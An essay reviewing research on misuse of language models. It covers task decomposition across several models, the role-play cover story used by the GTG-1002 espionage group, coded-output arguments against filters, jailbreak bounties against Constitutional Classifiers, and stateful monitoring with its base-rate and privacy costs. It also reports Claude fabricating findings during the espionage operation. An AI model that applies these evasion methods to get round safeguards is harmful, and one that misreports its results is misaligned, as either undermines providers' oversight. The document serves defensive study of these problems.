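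If a reader asks the crime-novel chatbot who is in prison during the sequel, H is zero, because anyone who knows the culprit knows the answer. The chatbot can then tell the reader very little except who is innocent. If the reader asks what the cook serves at the wedding, H is large, because knowing the culprit doesn't help, and the limit hardly matters. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that effective defences will inevitably make a model less useful to ordinary users. This is true where harmless and forbidden knowledge overlap, but under their limit the loss can be small on other subjects.

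### Unknown beliefs and an unknown worst case

To use this guarantee, a provider would have to decide which prior beliefs to protect against. An explanation of how a lock works might leak nothing to a locksmith, a little to a beginner, and a great deal to someone who needs only that detail to open a particular safe. To protect against the third person, the provider has to restrict answers that are harmless to nearly everyone else, but otherwise the guarantee doesn't cover the attacker who can gain the most from a single answer.

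The worst case L is also a maximum over every possible question, and nobody can check them all. Glukhov and colleagues start from a limit on single answers because, they acknowledge, checking all combinations of questions becomes harder as the number of questions grows. But enforcing that limit still requires knowing the most revealing single answer to any question, for any of the chosen beliefs. If a provider estimated L at 0.93 and it was really 3, returning 5.4% of real answers would leak up to 0.16 per answer, more than three times the limit, and the provider would have no sign of the error.

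Testers have an easier task, because they can choose the questions, know the correct answers and measure the probability that a particular attacker model assigns to each answer. Their results apply only to that attacker and those questions, but they can still show that one set of safeguards leaks more information than another.

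## Tasks divided between several models

The reader of the crime novel combined the chatbot's three lists on paper, but a second chatbot could have done this, even one that knows nothing about the novel and reasons poorly but will answer anything. If the reader pasted in the lists and asked who is on the first two but not the third, it would reply "the doctor". The publisher's chatbot never broke its rules, but the second chatbot could not have found the culprit without those lists.

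Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argue in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe by itself. This extends the earlier argument about permitted answers from a single model. When the user has several models, some parts of the task can be openly harmful, because a model with weak safeguards will do them.

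### The threat model

The attacker has a set of models. At each turn n, the attacker looks at the record of all earlier exchanges, picks a model mₙ and a prompt xₙ, and receives the output oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). A test r returns 1 if an output is the harmful product the attacker wants and 0 if it isn't. The attacker gives up after N turns, and succeeds if

r(oₙ) = 1 for some n ≤ N.

After three turns with the two chatbots, the record contains the three lists. None of them names the culprit, so r has returned 0 each time. The second chatbot's reply on the fourth turn passes the test.

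This test applies to the final product, whichever model wrote it, unlike the usual test for a jailbreak. If the set contains only one model, or several copies of it, the definition describes ordinary misuse of a single model.

Under this definition, an attacker who can already write the harmful product could succeed by asking any model to copy it out. To rule this out, Jones and colleagues assume that the attacker has limits. Either the process has to run automatically, using a strategy that a person fixed beforehand, or the models can do things that people can't. They mostly study the first case.

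Combining models helps an attacker when a task has a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The attacker can give the hard part to a frontier model, which has no reason to refuse it, and the easy part to a weaker model that won't refuse. Given the whole task, the frontier model would refuse and the weaker one would fail. The method offers much less if the hard part is also harmful, because the frontier model should refuse that too. It is unnecessary if the harmless part is easy, because the weaker model can do everything. How many dangerous tasks can be usefully divided this way is an empirical question.

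### The vulnerable-code experiment

The main experiment involved useful code that contains a deliberate security flaw. Someone might offer such code to an open-source project and exploit the flaw once others were using it. The frontier model did the ordinary programming, and the weaker model produced the flaw.

Jones and colleagues used 100 programming questions at the level of an advanced course, each with three possible flaws, which gave 300 cases. They used GPT-4 to check whether the code worked and whether it contained the flaw, and counted a case as a success only if both were true.

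For comparison, they gave each model the whole task in one request, and also had each model do the two parts by itself. The second comparison was needed because dividing the work could improve the results even with only one model. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, scored 0% both ways because it nearly always refused. For each weaker model, the table gives the better of its two single-model results.

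| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

In the best-known result, Llama 2 70B succeeded in 43% of cases when combined with Opus, while neither model succeeded in much more than 3% alone. That difference is too large to be due to chance. With Mixtral, the rate rose only from 25% to 31%, and a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten. When combined with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, Mixtral did slightly worse than it had alone.

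A weaker model seems to gain most when it can alter a program without breaking it but cannot write the program itself. Five models are too few to establish this, and Mistral 7B fits the pattern only loosely, since it did fairly well alone and still gained 25 points.

Jones and colleagues conclude that this kind of misuse will grow as both the frontier models and the weaker ones improve, but their evidence is better for the weaker models. Llama 2 70B succeeded in 39.0% of cases with Haiku, 39.3% with the mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet and 42.7% with Opus. These differences are within the margin of error, so almost any model that could write a decent program would have been good enough for these questions.

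#### How far the tasks flatter the method

Claude 3 Opus wrote both the programming questions and the lists of flaws. Each task therefore combined a harmless problem with a separate flaw, so it was certain to divide neatly into a harmless part and a harmful one. A real attacker starts with a goal and has to find a way to divide it, which may not exist. The 43% success rate applies to tasks that were easy to divide, and doesn't measure how common such tasks are.

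Another weakness is the use of GPT-4 as the judge. Jones and colleagues chose it because paying experts to check all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and some of the researchers had trouble judging the code without a model's help. If GPT-4 overrated polished code, it would have favoured the combinations, in which a frontier model wrote most of the code. That bias would have to be very strong to produce a jump from 3% to 43%.

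Jones and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by labelling the results themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which system had produced them. They combined two image generators to produce explicit pictures that the stronger one, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, would refuse to make. On three sets of 100 descriptions, the combination succeeded in 14%, 30% and 54% of cases, while either generator alone succeeded in at most 4%, 2% and 12%.

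In both of these experiments, a person decided in advance how to divide the task. Jones and colleagues also tried letting the weaker model decide. It generated harmless questions for the frontier model and used the answers as examples. On 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus. This gain was clearer than Mixtral's in the first experiment, so its poor result there may be due more to the task than to the model. Mistral 7B stayed below 7% with every frontier model.

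In the least realistic experiment, models had to write political messages that would lower a social media user's opinion of a politician. GPT-4 simulated the users, based on old posts from accounts run by a Russian disinformation operation. Combining models helped more when the same set of messages had to work on two users, which fits the idea that the frontier model matters most for harder tasks. But the experiment can't show whether the messages would have persuaded real people.

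### Newer models

Claude 3 dates from 2024 and Llama 2 from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Open-weight models in 2026 could probably answer most of the programming questions without help, so a fair repeat would need harder questions. No such repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published.

Related experiments suggest that the basic mechanism still works. In tests by Brown and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues, weaker models got useful replies from GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on a frontier model's permitted answers and closed about 40% of the capability gap between the two in their test domain.

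### What documented misuse looks like

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

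The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, gave them to separate copies of Claude, and kept track of the attack as a whole. The operators also lied to Claude, saying that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic describes this role play as the key to getting Claude to take part.

The lie was in effect a prompt-level jailbreak, and it probably also made dividing the work more effective. A security firm routinely tests whether passwords work with the owner's permission, but an intruder who does the same commits a crime, so the task looked harmless only in light of the lie. Anthropic's account doesn't show how far the group would have got by only lying or only dividing the work.

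GTG-1002 is also weak evidence for the claim about several models. Copies of Claude count as one model under Jones and colleagues' definition. The group may have used other models, but Anthropic can observe only what people do with Claude.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, so they still needed skill at the end, even with the work divided.

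Later reports cover more varied cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who worked on covert influence campaigns.

| Case | How the user divided the work | What the user misrepresented | Evidence of a second model |
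|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Small tasks for separate copies of Claude | Who the operators were and why they were asking | None |
| Iranian surveillance software | Ordinary-looking programming requests, some in later, smaller sessions | Nothing reported | None |
| Weapons software group in Yemen | Many sessions, with different roles for different copies of Claude | The purpose of the software | None |
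| Platform for life-science researchers | Sensitive requests separated from the rest | The reason for building the sorting system | Yes, a competitor's model |
| Chinese influence campaign | Editing in ChatGPT, other work elsewhere | Nothing reported | The user's own statements |

The Iranian case is the clearest example of a user dividing a task without a cover story, although the user needed only one model. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke up the work. This supports the argument that a user can still get some of what they need after a model refuses the direct request.

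A combined result can still be far from a working product, as the case of the group in Yemen shows. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members were asking Claude why the test had failed.

The research platform comes closest to sharing work between different models. Its developer built a system that sent a competitor's more permissive model requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code, and the developer told it that the aim was to deal with excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit some of the research documents. Anthropic considered parts of the research dangerous but doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. The platform passed on whole requests, whereas Jones and colleagues' method splits a task so that the stronger model does the hard part.

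The influence campaign divided the work in almost the opposite way. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation. The harmful planning had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, leaving it only the easy and harmless editing. The user also claimed that colleagues ran open-weight models on their own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Few people saw the campaign's posts.

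The use of several models together seems to be growing. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for another company's video generator. A group of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT about automating more of their phishing work with the Chinese model DeepSeek, though OpenAI doesn't know whether they did. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI mostly saw people improving tactics they already used. Someone who writes a script with one tool and makes the video with another may simply be choosing the best tool for each job.

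Other attackers don't divide tasks between models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that had ChatGPT write comments and make images about American technology policy. Short political comments are easy to write, and most of the requests weren't obviously forbidden, so a second model would have added little. OpenAI doesn't know why the groups preferred ChatGPT to Chinese models.

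In the published cases, attackers divide tasks, and some use more than one model. No case clearly shows a frontier model doing the hard, harmless part of a task while a weaker model does the easy, harmful part. The closest is a Russian-speaking group that obtained building blocks of code from ChatGPT and probably assembled them elsewhere, perhaps without any other model.

This gap in the evidence is hard to interpret, because a company sees only the requests that reach its own model. If the method worked as Jones and colleagues describe, the frontier developer would receive ordinary programming questions, and anyone running the weaker model privately would leave no record with a provider. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. The reports therefore can't show whether the method is common or rare.

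### Whether the attacker needs the frontier model

If an open-weight model can do the whole task, the attacker has no reason to involve a company that might notice. The code experiment gives some support for this, since Mixtral managed a quarter of the cases alone and gained little from Opus. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier on average, so a particular combination of models may not stay useful for long.

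Jones and colleagues would answer that the newest models improve too. Once open-weight models can write the programs of 2024, the hard part of a new task will be something only the newest models can do. This is reasonable, but it assumes that attackers want results at the limit of what AI can do. OpenAI found that the hackers in its October 2025 report had gained only what they could have got from public sources. People with such modest aims can use whichever model is convenient.

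Better-resourced attackers can run a model of their own. Anthropic describes one user, probably a Chinese defence researcher, who used a private model alongside Claude to build military software. The user evidently still found Claude useful, but Anthropic doesn't suggest that the private model took over work Claude had refused.

A jailbreak might also be easier than combining models. Jones and colleagues tried only weak jailbreaks on the frontier models, and they accept that stronger ones might have beaten the combinations on some tasks. They claim that combining models would still be possible if jailbreaks became too difficult or stopped working, because the frontier model is only doing what its developer intended. Attackers therefore have more reason to divide the task as developers get better at blocking jailbreaks.

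### Who is responsible for a combined result

The person who asks for a hidden flaw is responsible for it, but it is much less clear which developer should have prevented it. Measuring each model's marginal uplift gives conflicting answers.

Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 42.7% of cases. The rate falls to 3.3% without Opus and to zero without Llama, so Opus seems to contribute 39.4 percentage points and Llama all 42.7. Together, these contributions add up to nearly twice the total. Both almost disappear if the attacker can replace the missing model. The rate is 39.0% with Haiku in place of Opus, and it rises to 49.7% with Mistral 7B in place of Llama. Each developer could then correctly say that withdrawing its model would have made little difference.

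The developers also have few good options. The frontier developer could deny an attacker the harmless part only by refusing ordinary programming questions, which would make the model useless to many honest customers. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse the harmful part, but users can remove that training.

Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test new models in combination with others and keep testing after release, because each new model creates new combinations. Such tests would uncover problems that testing one model at a time misses. But a frontier model could pass in January and fail in June without having changed, because another company had released a better open-weight model in May. The frontier model's developer would then have to decide whether to restrict harmless help that the model had been giving safely for months.

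## Defences that judge a series of requests

A developer who doesn't want to refuse ordinary questions can use a stateful defence, which judges a user's series of requests together instead of each request alone. Many safeguards still judge a single request or exchange, and the best of them already stop most jailbreaks.

### Classifiers that judge one exchange

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The company first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content it allows and forbids. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers of each kind. Anthropic varies these by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and trains two classifiers on the result. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the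 model writes it and estimates after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, it stops the answer. When a new kind of misuse appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training data.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. The 183 who actively took part spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it over two months. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

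Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation and tested it on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000. These modest increases were measured on this version, not on the one that withstood 3,000 hours of human attack.

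In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A real attacker would have found it harder, because participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

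Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that some of the remaining weaknesses came from reading requests and answers separately. An answer can look harmless by itself and harmful next to the request. They therefore trained an "exchange classifier" that reads both together, which took 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, they put a lighter classifier in front of it that screens everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the lighter classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

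In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Running cost, older system = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
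| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak but no universal one. That count is too small to prove that this system is safer than the oldest one. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together are better evidence, because testers found 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts on them, less than half the oldest system's rate.

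The improvement in refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic describes 0.05% as a drop of 87% from the original classifiers, whose refusal rate it gives as 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own copy of the older system, and against that figure the drop is about a third. (The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* has different numbers because it presents the two-stage version as the finished system.)

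All of these systems can be broken. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In Zhu and colleagues' later tests, Boundary Point Jailbreaking also got past the classifiers on three Claude models.

Reading the answer together with the request helped because it gave the classifier more context. It would not help against the crime-novel reader, because each of the three exchanges that revealed the culprit is harmless on its own.

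### Proofs about judging a single text

Besides the argument about combining permitted answers, *LLM Censorship* contains two proofs about filters that judge a text by its meaning. Glukhov and colleagues base one on Rice's theorem, a result about computer programs. Suppose the crime-novel chatbot can write programs, and the publisher forbids any program that prints the culprit's name. A reader asks for a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and prints the name if it finds one. Mathematicians have looked for such a number for centuries without finding one or proving that none exists. A filter would have to work out whether one exists to decide whether the program breaks the rule.

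By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly judge every program against a rule about what programs do, unless the rule is trivial, meaning that every program satisfies it or none does.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because it assumes machines with unlimited memory, while real models handle texts of limited length on ordinary computers. They argue that predicting what a program will do is still hard in practice, as developers of virus scanners know. The theorem also does not rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't verify. Such a filter would let no forbidden program through, but it would refuse a great many harmless ones.

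The other proof does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden when it is in code, as long as the user can decode it. If x is a forbidden text and g is a reversible code, then:

if x is forbidden and the user knows how to reverse g, then g(x) is forbidden

Suppose a reader and the chatbot have agreed that "The cook serves salmon" means "The doctor did it". The publisher would want to block the sentence about salmon. But a filter that reads only the answer has no access to the reader's codes, and any sentence could stand for a forbidden one under some code. If the filter has to block every sentence that might be a forbidden one in code, it must block them all. It can therefore permit either no texts or all of them.

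The proof assumes a model that can apply any code the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues note that models make mistakes with such instructions, though a model that can run programs may be reliable enough. The proof also assumes that the filter has no information about the code, but an exchange classifier often has some, because the user usually has to explain the code in the request. For filters on requests, Glukhov and colleagues reply that the explanation may itself be a program, and it is difficult to predict what programs do.

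A more basic weakness is that the proof treats a possible meaning as if it were the actual one. Nearly everyone who reads that the cook serves salmon learns only about the dinner. A classifier that estimates probabilities can let the sentence through and almost always be right. The proof rules out only a guarantee that it will be right every time. Glukhov and colleagues mention that returning only answers from a pre-approved list would come much closer to a guarantee, but this restriction would cost the model much of its usefulness.

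#### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims more: for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards institute, and adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. The proof imagines a checker that verifies proofs about the prompts a policy forbids. It goes as follows:

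1. Choose a large number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words. T is therefore true for some of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of T for some x. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, from the shortest upwards, until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that x.
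4. This program consists of fixed instructions and the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. If the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
5. The program would output a prompt that, according to T, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify T, even where T is true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from these steps. T concerns the length of the programs that could output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining this length. The x in the proof is itself a prompt that the policy already blocks. The conclusion also can't be true of every guardrail, since no prompt evades one that refuses everything.

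Vassilev gives a second version for prompts of limited length, since real models can process only so much text at once. In one of that version's two cases, T is false, so the checker's failure to verify it is not a limitation.

The conclusion may still be right about useful models. The UK AI Security Institute has found a way past every system it reported testing, but that evidence comes from attacking models, not from the theorem.

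#### Existence and cost

A proof that an attack exists does not show how long the attack takes to find. A lock with a million combinations certainly has one that opens it, but a thief who tries a new combination every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 58 days on average to find it. The lock is useful if someone will notice the thief before then, unless the combination is posted online.

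Attacks on classifiers take effort of this kind. Four jailbreaks of Anthropic's older system worked on all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. The only jailbreak that worked on all eight against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. That is only one case, and the hours skilled testers spend are a poor guide to the effort needed once software does the searching. But defenders can hope to change how much effort an attack takes, and no impossibility proof includes that quantity.

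Vassilev also wants new attacks to require more resources than attackers have. The proof doesn't show attackers how to write a successful prompt, so he thinks defenders can still make progress. In a NIST announcement, he recommends that they keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

However, someone who combines permitted answers doesn't need a jailbreak. Better classifiers make jailbreaking harder, but they don't make it harder to ask questions that the rules allow. Glukhov and colleagues argue that providers should therefore borrow from computer security, which has long dealt with unsolvable problems by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do.

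### Testing a defence that follows the user

Brown and colleagues designed their benchmark to test this kind of monitoring. The attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that has them, and wants to complete a harmful task without being refused or noticed. The defender can link all of a user's requests to one account, even across separate conversations. The defence succeeds if it flags the attacker before the task is finished, and it should not flag ordinary users.

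As an example of misuse that only a series of requests reveals, Brown and colleagues cite people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. These people asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as thousands of honest applicants do. The provider had to compare many conversations to detect the fraud.

#### Why the questions must be both refused and difficult

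A benchmark for these defences needs questions that the strong model refuses when asked directly. Otherwise, the attacker has no reason to divide them up, and the defender has nothing to detect. The weak model must also be unable to answer them, or the attacker wouldn't need the strong model and detecting the attack would prevent nothing. Finally, a strong model without safeguards must be able to answer them, or no attack could succeed.

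Older tests fail one of the two conditions. Claude models answered nearly every WMDP question directly. On HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime requests, most of the weak models that Brown and colleagues tried scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak, so a stronger model could add little.

Few questions meet all the conditions. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidates. Strong models agreed on an answer to 4,042 of them, Claude refused 1,227 of those, and only 50 biology questions were also too difficult for the weak models. These 50 seem to test knowledge of biology, because across ten models, scores on them correlated strongly with general ability in biology (0.94), while scores on the WMDP biology questions hardly did (0.11).

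Besides uplift over the weak model, Brown and colleagues measure how easily a detector can recognise an attack. They use AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

#### One request or many

Brown and colleagues used sub-questions that a model had written for the refused questions as the harmful items, and sub-questions written for ordinary WMDP questions as the harmless ones. Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on decomposition. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. Even after training on examples of decomposition, it ranked the harmless item as more harmful in about a quarter of the pairs of one harmful and one harmless item.

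The stateful defence gives each of a user's requests a suspicion score. It passes up to 30 of the highest-scoring requests to a language model, which decides whether together they suggest misuse. If they do, the provider refuses the user's further requests. Each simulated user had made between 10 and 400 requests.

| Detector | AUC for decomposition, one request | AUC for decomposition, a user's series |
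|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (8 billion parameters), trained on examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more from reading the series, probably because it was better at working out how the requests were connected. Someone who sees the crime-novel reader's three questions together might notice that each one rules out suspects. To notice this, a detector has to reason about the plot, not just recognise suspicious words.

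The test is unrealistic in some ways that made the defender's job easier and others that made it harder. The same small model wrote the attacks used for training and testing, which helped the defender. But the "harmless" users were also asking about hazardous biology, which made them much harder to tell from attackers than people who want help with a holiday or a spreadsheet. The test also doesn't show how well the defence works against someone who needs very few questions. The crime-novel reader needed only three, and a detector that needs a clear pattern may flag such a person too late.

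### Rare misuse among many ordinary users

Brown and colleagues found that precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls when harmful requests make up a smaller part of the total. This affects any detector of something rare, and misuse is much rarer in real use than in their test.

Suppose the crime-novel chatbot has a million readers, and 100 of them are collecting clues to post the endings online. The publisher uses a detector that flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 clue collectors and 9,999 other readers, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

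| Detector | Clue collectors flagged | Ordinary readers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| AUC of 0.86, wrongly flags 1% | 21 | 9,999 | 0.2% |

The last row is based on the best AUC from Brown and colleagues' test and the assumption that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. Such a detector would miss 79 of the 100 clue collectors and still flag almost ten thousand innocent readers.

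The publisher's response to the flags matters as much as their number. Closing 10,000 accounts to stop 21 people would be absurd, but a second, more careful check might be reasonable. With the detector in the first row, a check that kept 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones would leave 81 clue collectors and about 100 ordinary readers, few enough to review by hand.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both assess the same questions in the same way, an innocent user whom one wrongly flags will probably be flagged by the other too. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. A provider might get a similar benefit by checking different kinds of evidence, such as the content of a user's questions and the account's history.

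### Several accounts, several providers

A stateful defence can connect requests only if it can trace them to the same person. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker may have more than one account, but argue that extra accounts require money and effort, and that opening and switching between them can itself look unusual to a provider. They also suggest that providers could verify customers' identities more strictly, as anti-money-laundering laws require banks to do.

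They cite the GTG-1002 spying operation as evidence that monitoring accounts can work, because Anthropic identified the accounts and banned them. But the group behind the operation had already broken into some of its targets, so monitoring limited the harm without preventing it.

A detector can also wrongly group requests from different people. A company that builds an app on a language model may send the requests of thousands of people through one account. If the detector treats them as one user, it could find a pattern that seems harmful in questions that different people asked independently.

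No provider has a record of what its customers ask elsewhere, or of what another company's model does with the answers. If the crime-novel reader gets one list from the publisher's chatbot and the other two from two different bookshops' chatbots, each company has a record of only one harmless question.

Companies could close part of this gap by sharing information. The sharing made public in 2026 mostly covers methods and finished cases. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on operations they have stopped, Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the Frontier Model Forum's rating framework gives companies common terms for such reports. Sharing of this kind helps a company recognise a technique or fix a broken safeguard, but it wouldn't reveal that a customer's harmless-looking question completes a set of questions begun on another company's service. To discover that,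 companies would have to exchange information about individual customers, and the base-rate example suggests that most of those customers would have done nothing wrong.

### Privacy and harm to researchers

A provider that judges a series of requests has to keep a record of them. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, often because they don't want to ask anyone they know. Brown and colleagues' design needs to keep only 30 requests per user instead of the full history, but those are the 30 that look worst out of context. A novelist's record could alarm someone who didn't know the questions were for a book.

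Providers can also look for patterns across many conversations without building a file on each person. Anthropic's tool Clio groups millions of conversation snippets by subject and can reveal coordinated abuse. Brown and colleagues point out that Clio's developers have published no figures on how well it detects misuse and don't consider defences aimed at individual users. Grouping conversations seems better suited to finding a campaign of many similar requests than to finding one person with three unusual questions.

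Scientists and security specialists are likely to suffer most from false alarms because their ordinary work resembles what the detectors are meant to flag. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. An average refusal rate can hide such differences between groups of users. Suppose a system refuses 0.05% of all requests, scientists make 1% of the requests, and half of the refusals fall on them. The system would refuse 1 in 40 of the scientists' requests but only about 1 in 4,000 of everyone else's.

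Judging a series of requests could make wrongful refusals worse. When a classifier wrongly blocks one question, a virologist loses one answer, but a stateful defence may classify the virologist as dangerous after months of questions about viruses and then refuse everything. Researchers who meet too many refusals may also turn to a less protected service, as the developer of the life-science platform in Anthropic's misuse report did.

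### Verified access

Providers can reduce this harm by checking who their users are and giving some of them more access. A provider can then compare a virologist's questions with what virologists normally ask, and doesn't have to guess the purpose of each one. Anthropic did something like this in June 2026, when it reserved Mythos 5 for trusted partners. A provider could also use switchable modules like those of Roland and colleagues to vary how much sensitive knowledge the model itself has for each group of users.

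Verification changes the base-rate calculation. If the publisher knows that 5,000 of the 9,999 wrongly flagged readers are professional reviewers who have signed an agreement not to reveal endings, it can set their flags aside and examine half as many. This is risky because a reviewer might break the agreement or lend someone the account. Verification establishes who a person is, which is only indirect evidence of what they will do, so the provider still has reason to monitor verified accounts, especially if those accounts have access to more dangerous capabilities than everyone else's.

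Verifying users is also harder than it sounds. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic could not reliably check even its users' nationality in real time. To verify a scientist, a provider must confirm their identity, employer and legitimate reason for the work, and keep checking as people change jobs. Large universities and security firms can easily supply this evidence. A retired chemist, a student or a researcher at a small institute abroad may not be able to, even if their reasons are good.

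Verified access doesn't stop ordinary users from combining permitted answers, but it gives a provider more freedom to restrict those answers. A strict limit on leakage, like the one that would give users a real answer only about one time in twenty, would be intolerable if it applied to everyone asking about a sensitive subject. A provider could apply it only to unverified accounts, but this would burden people who have ordinary reasons to ask and nobody to vouch for them.
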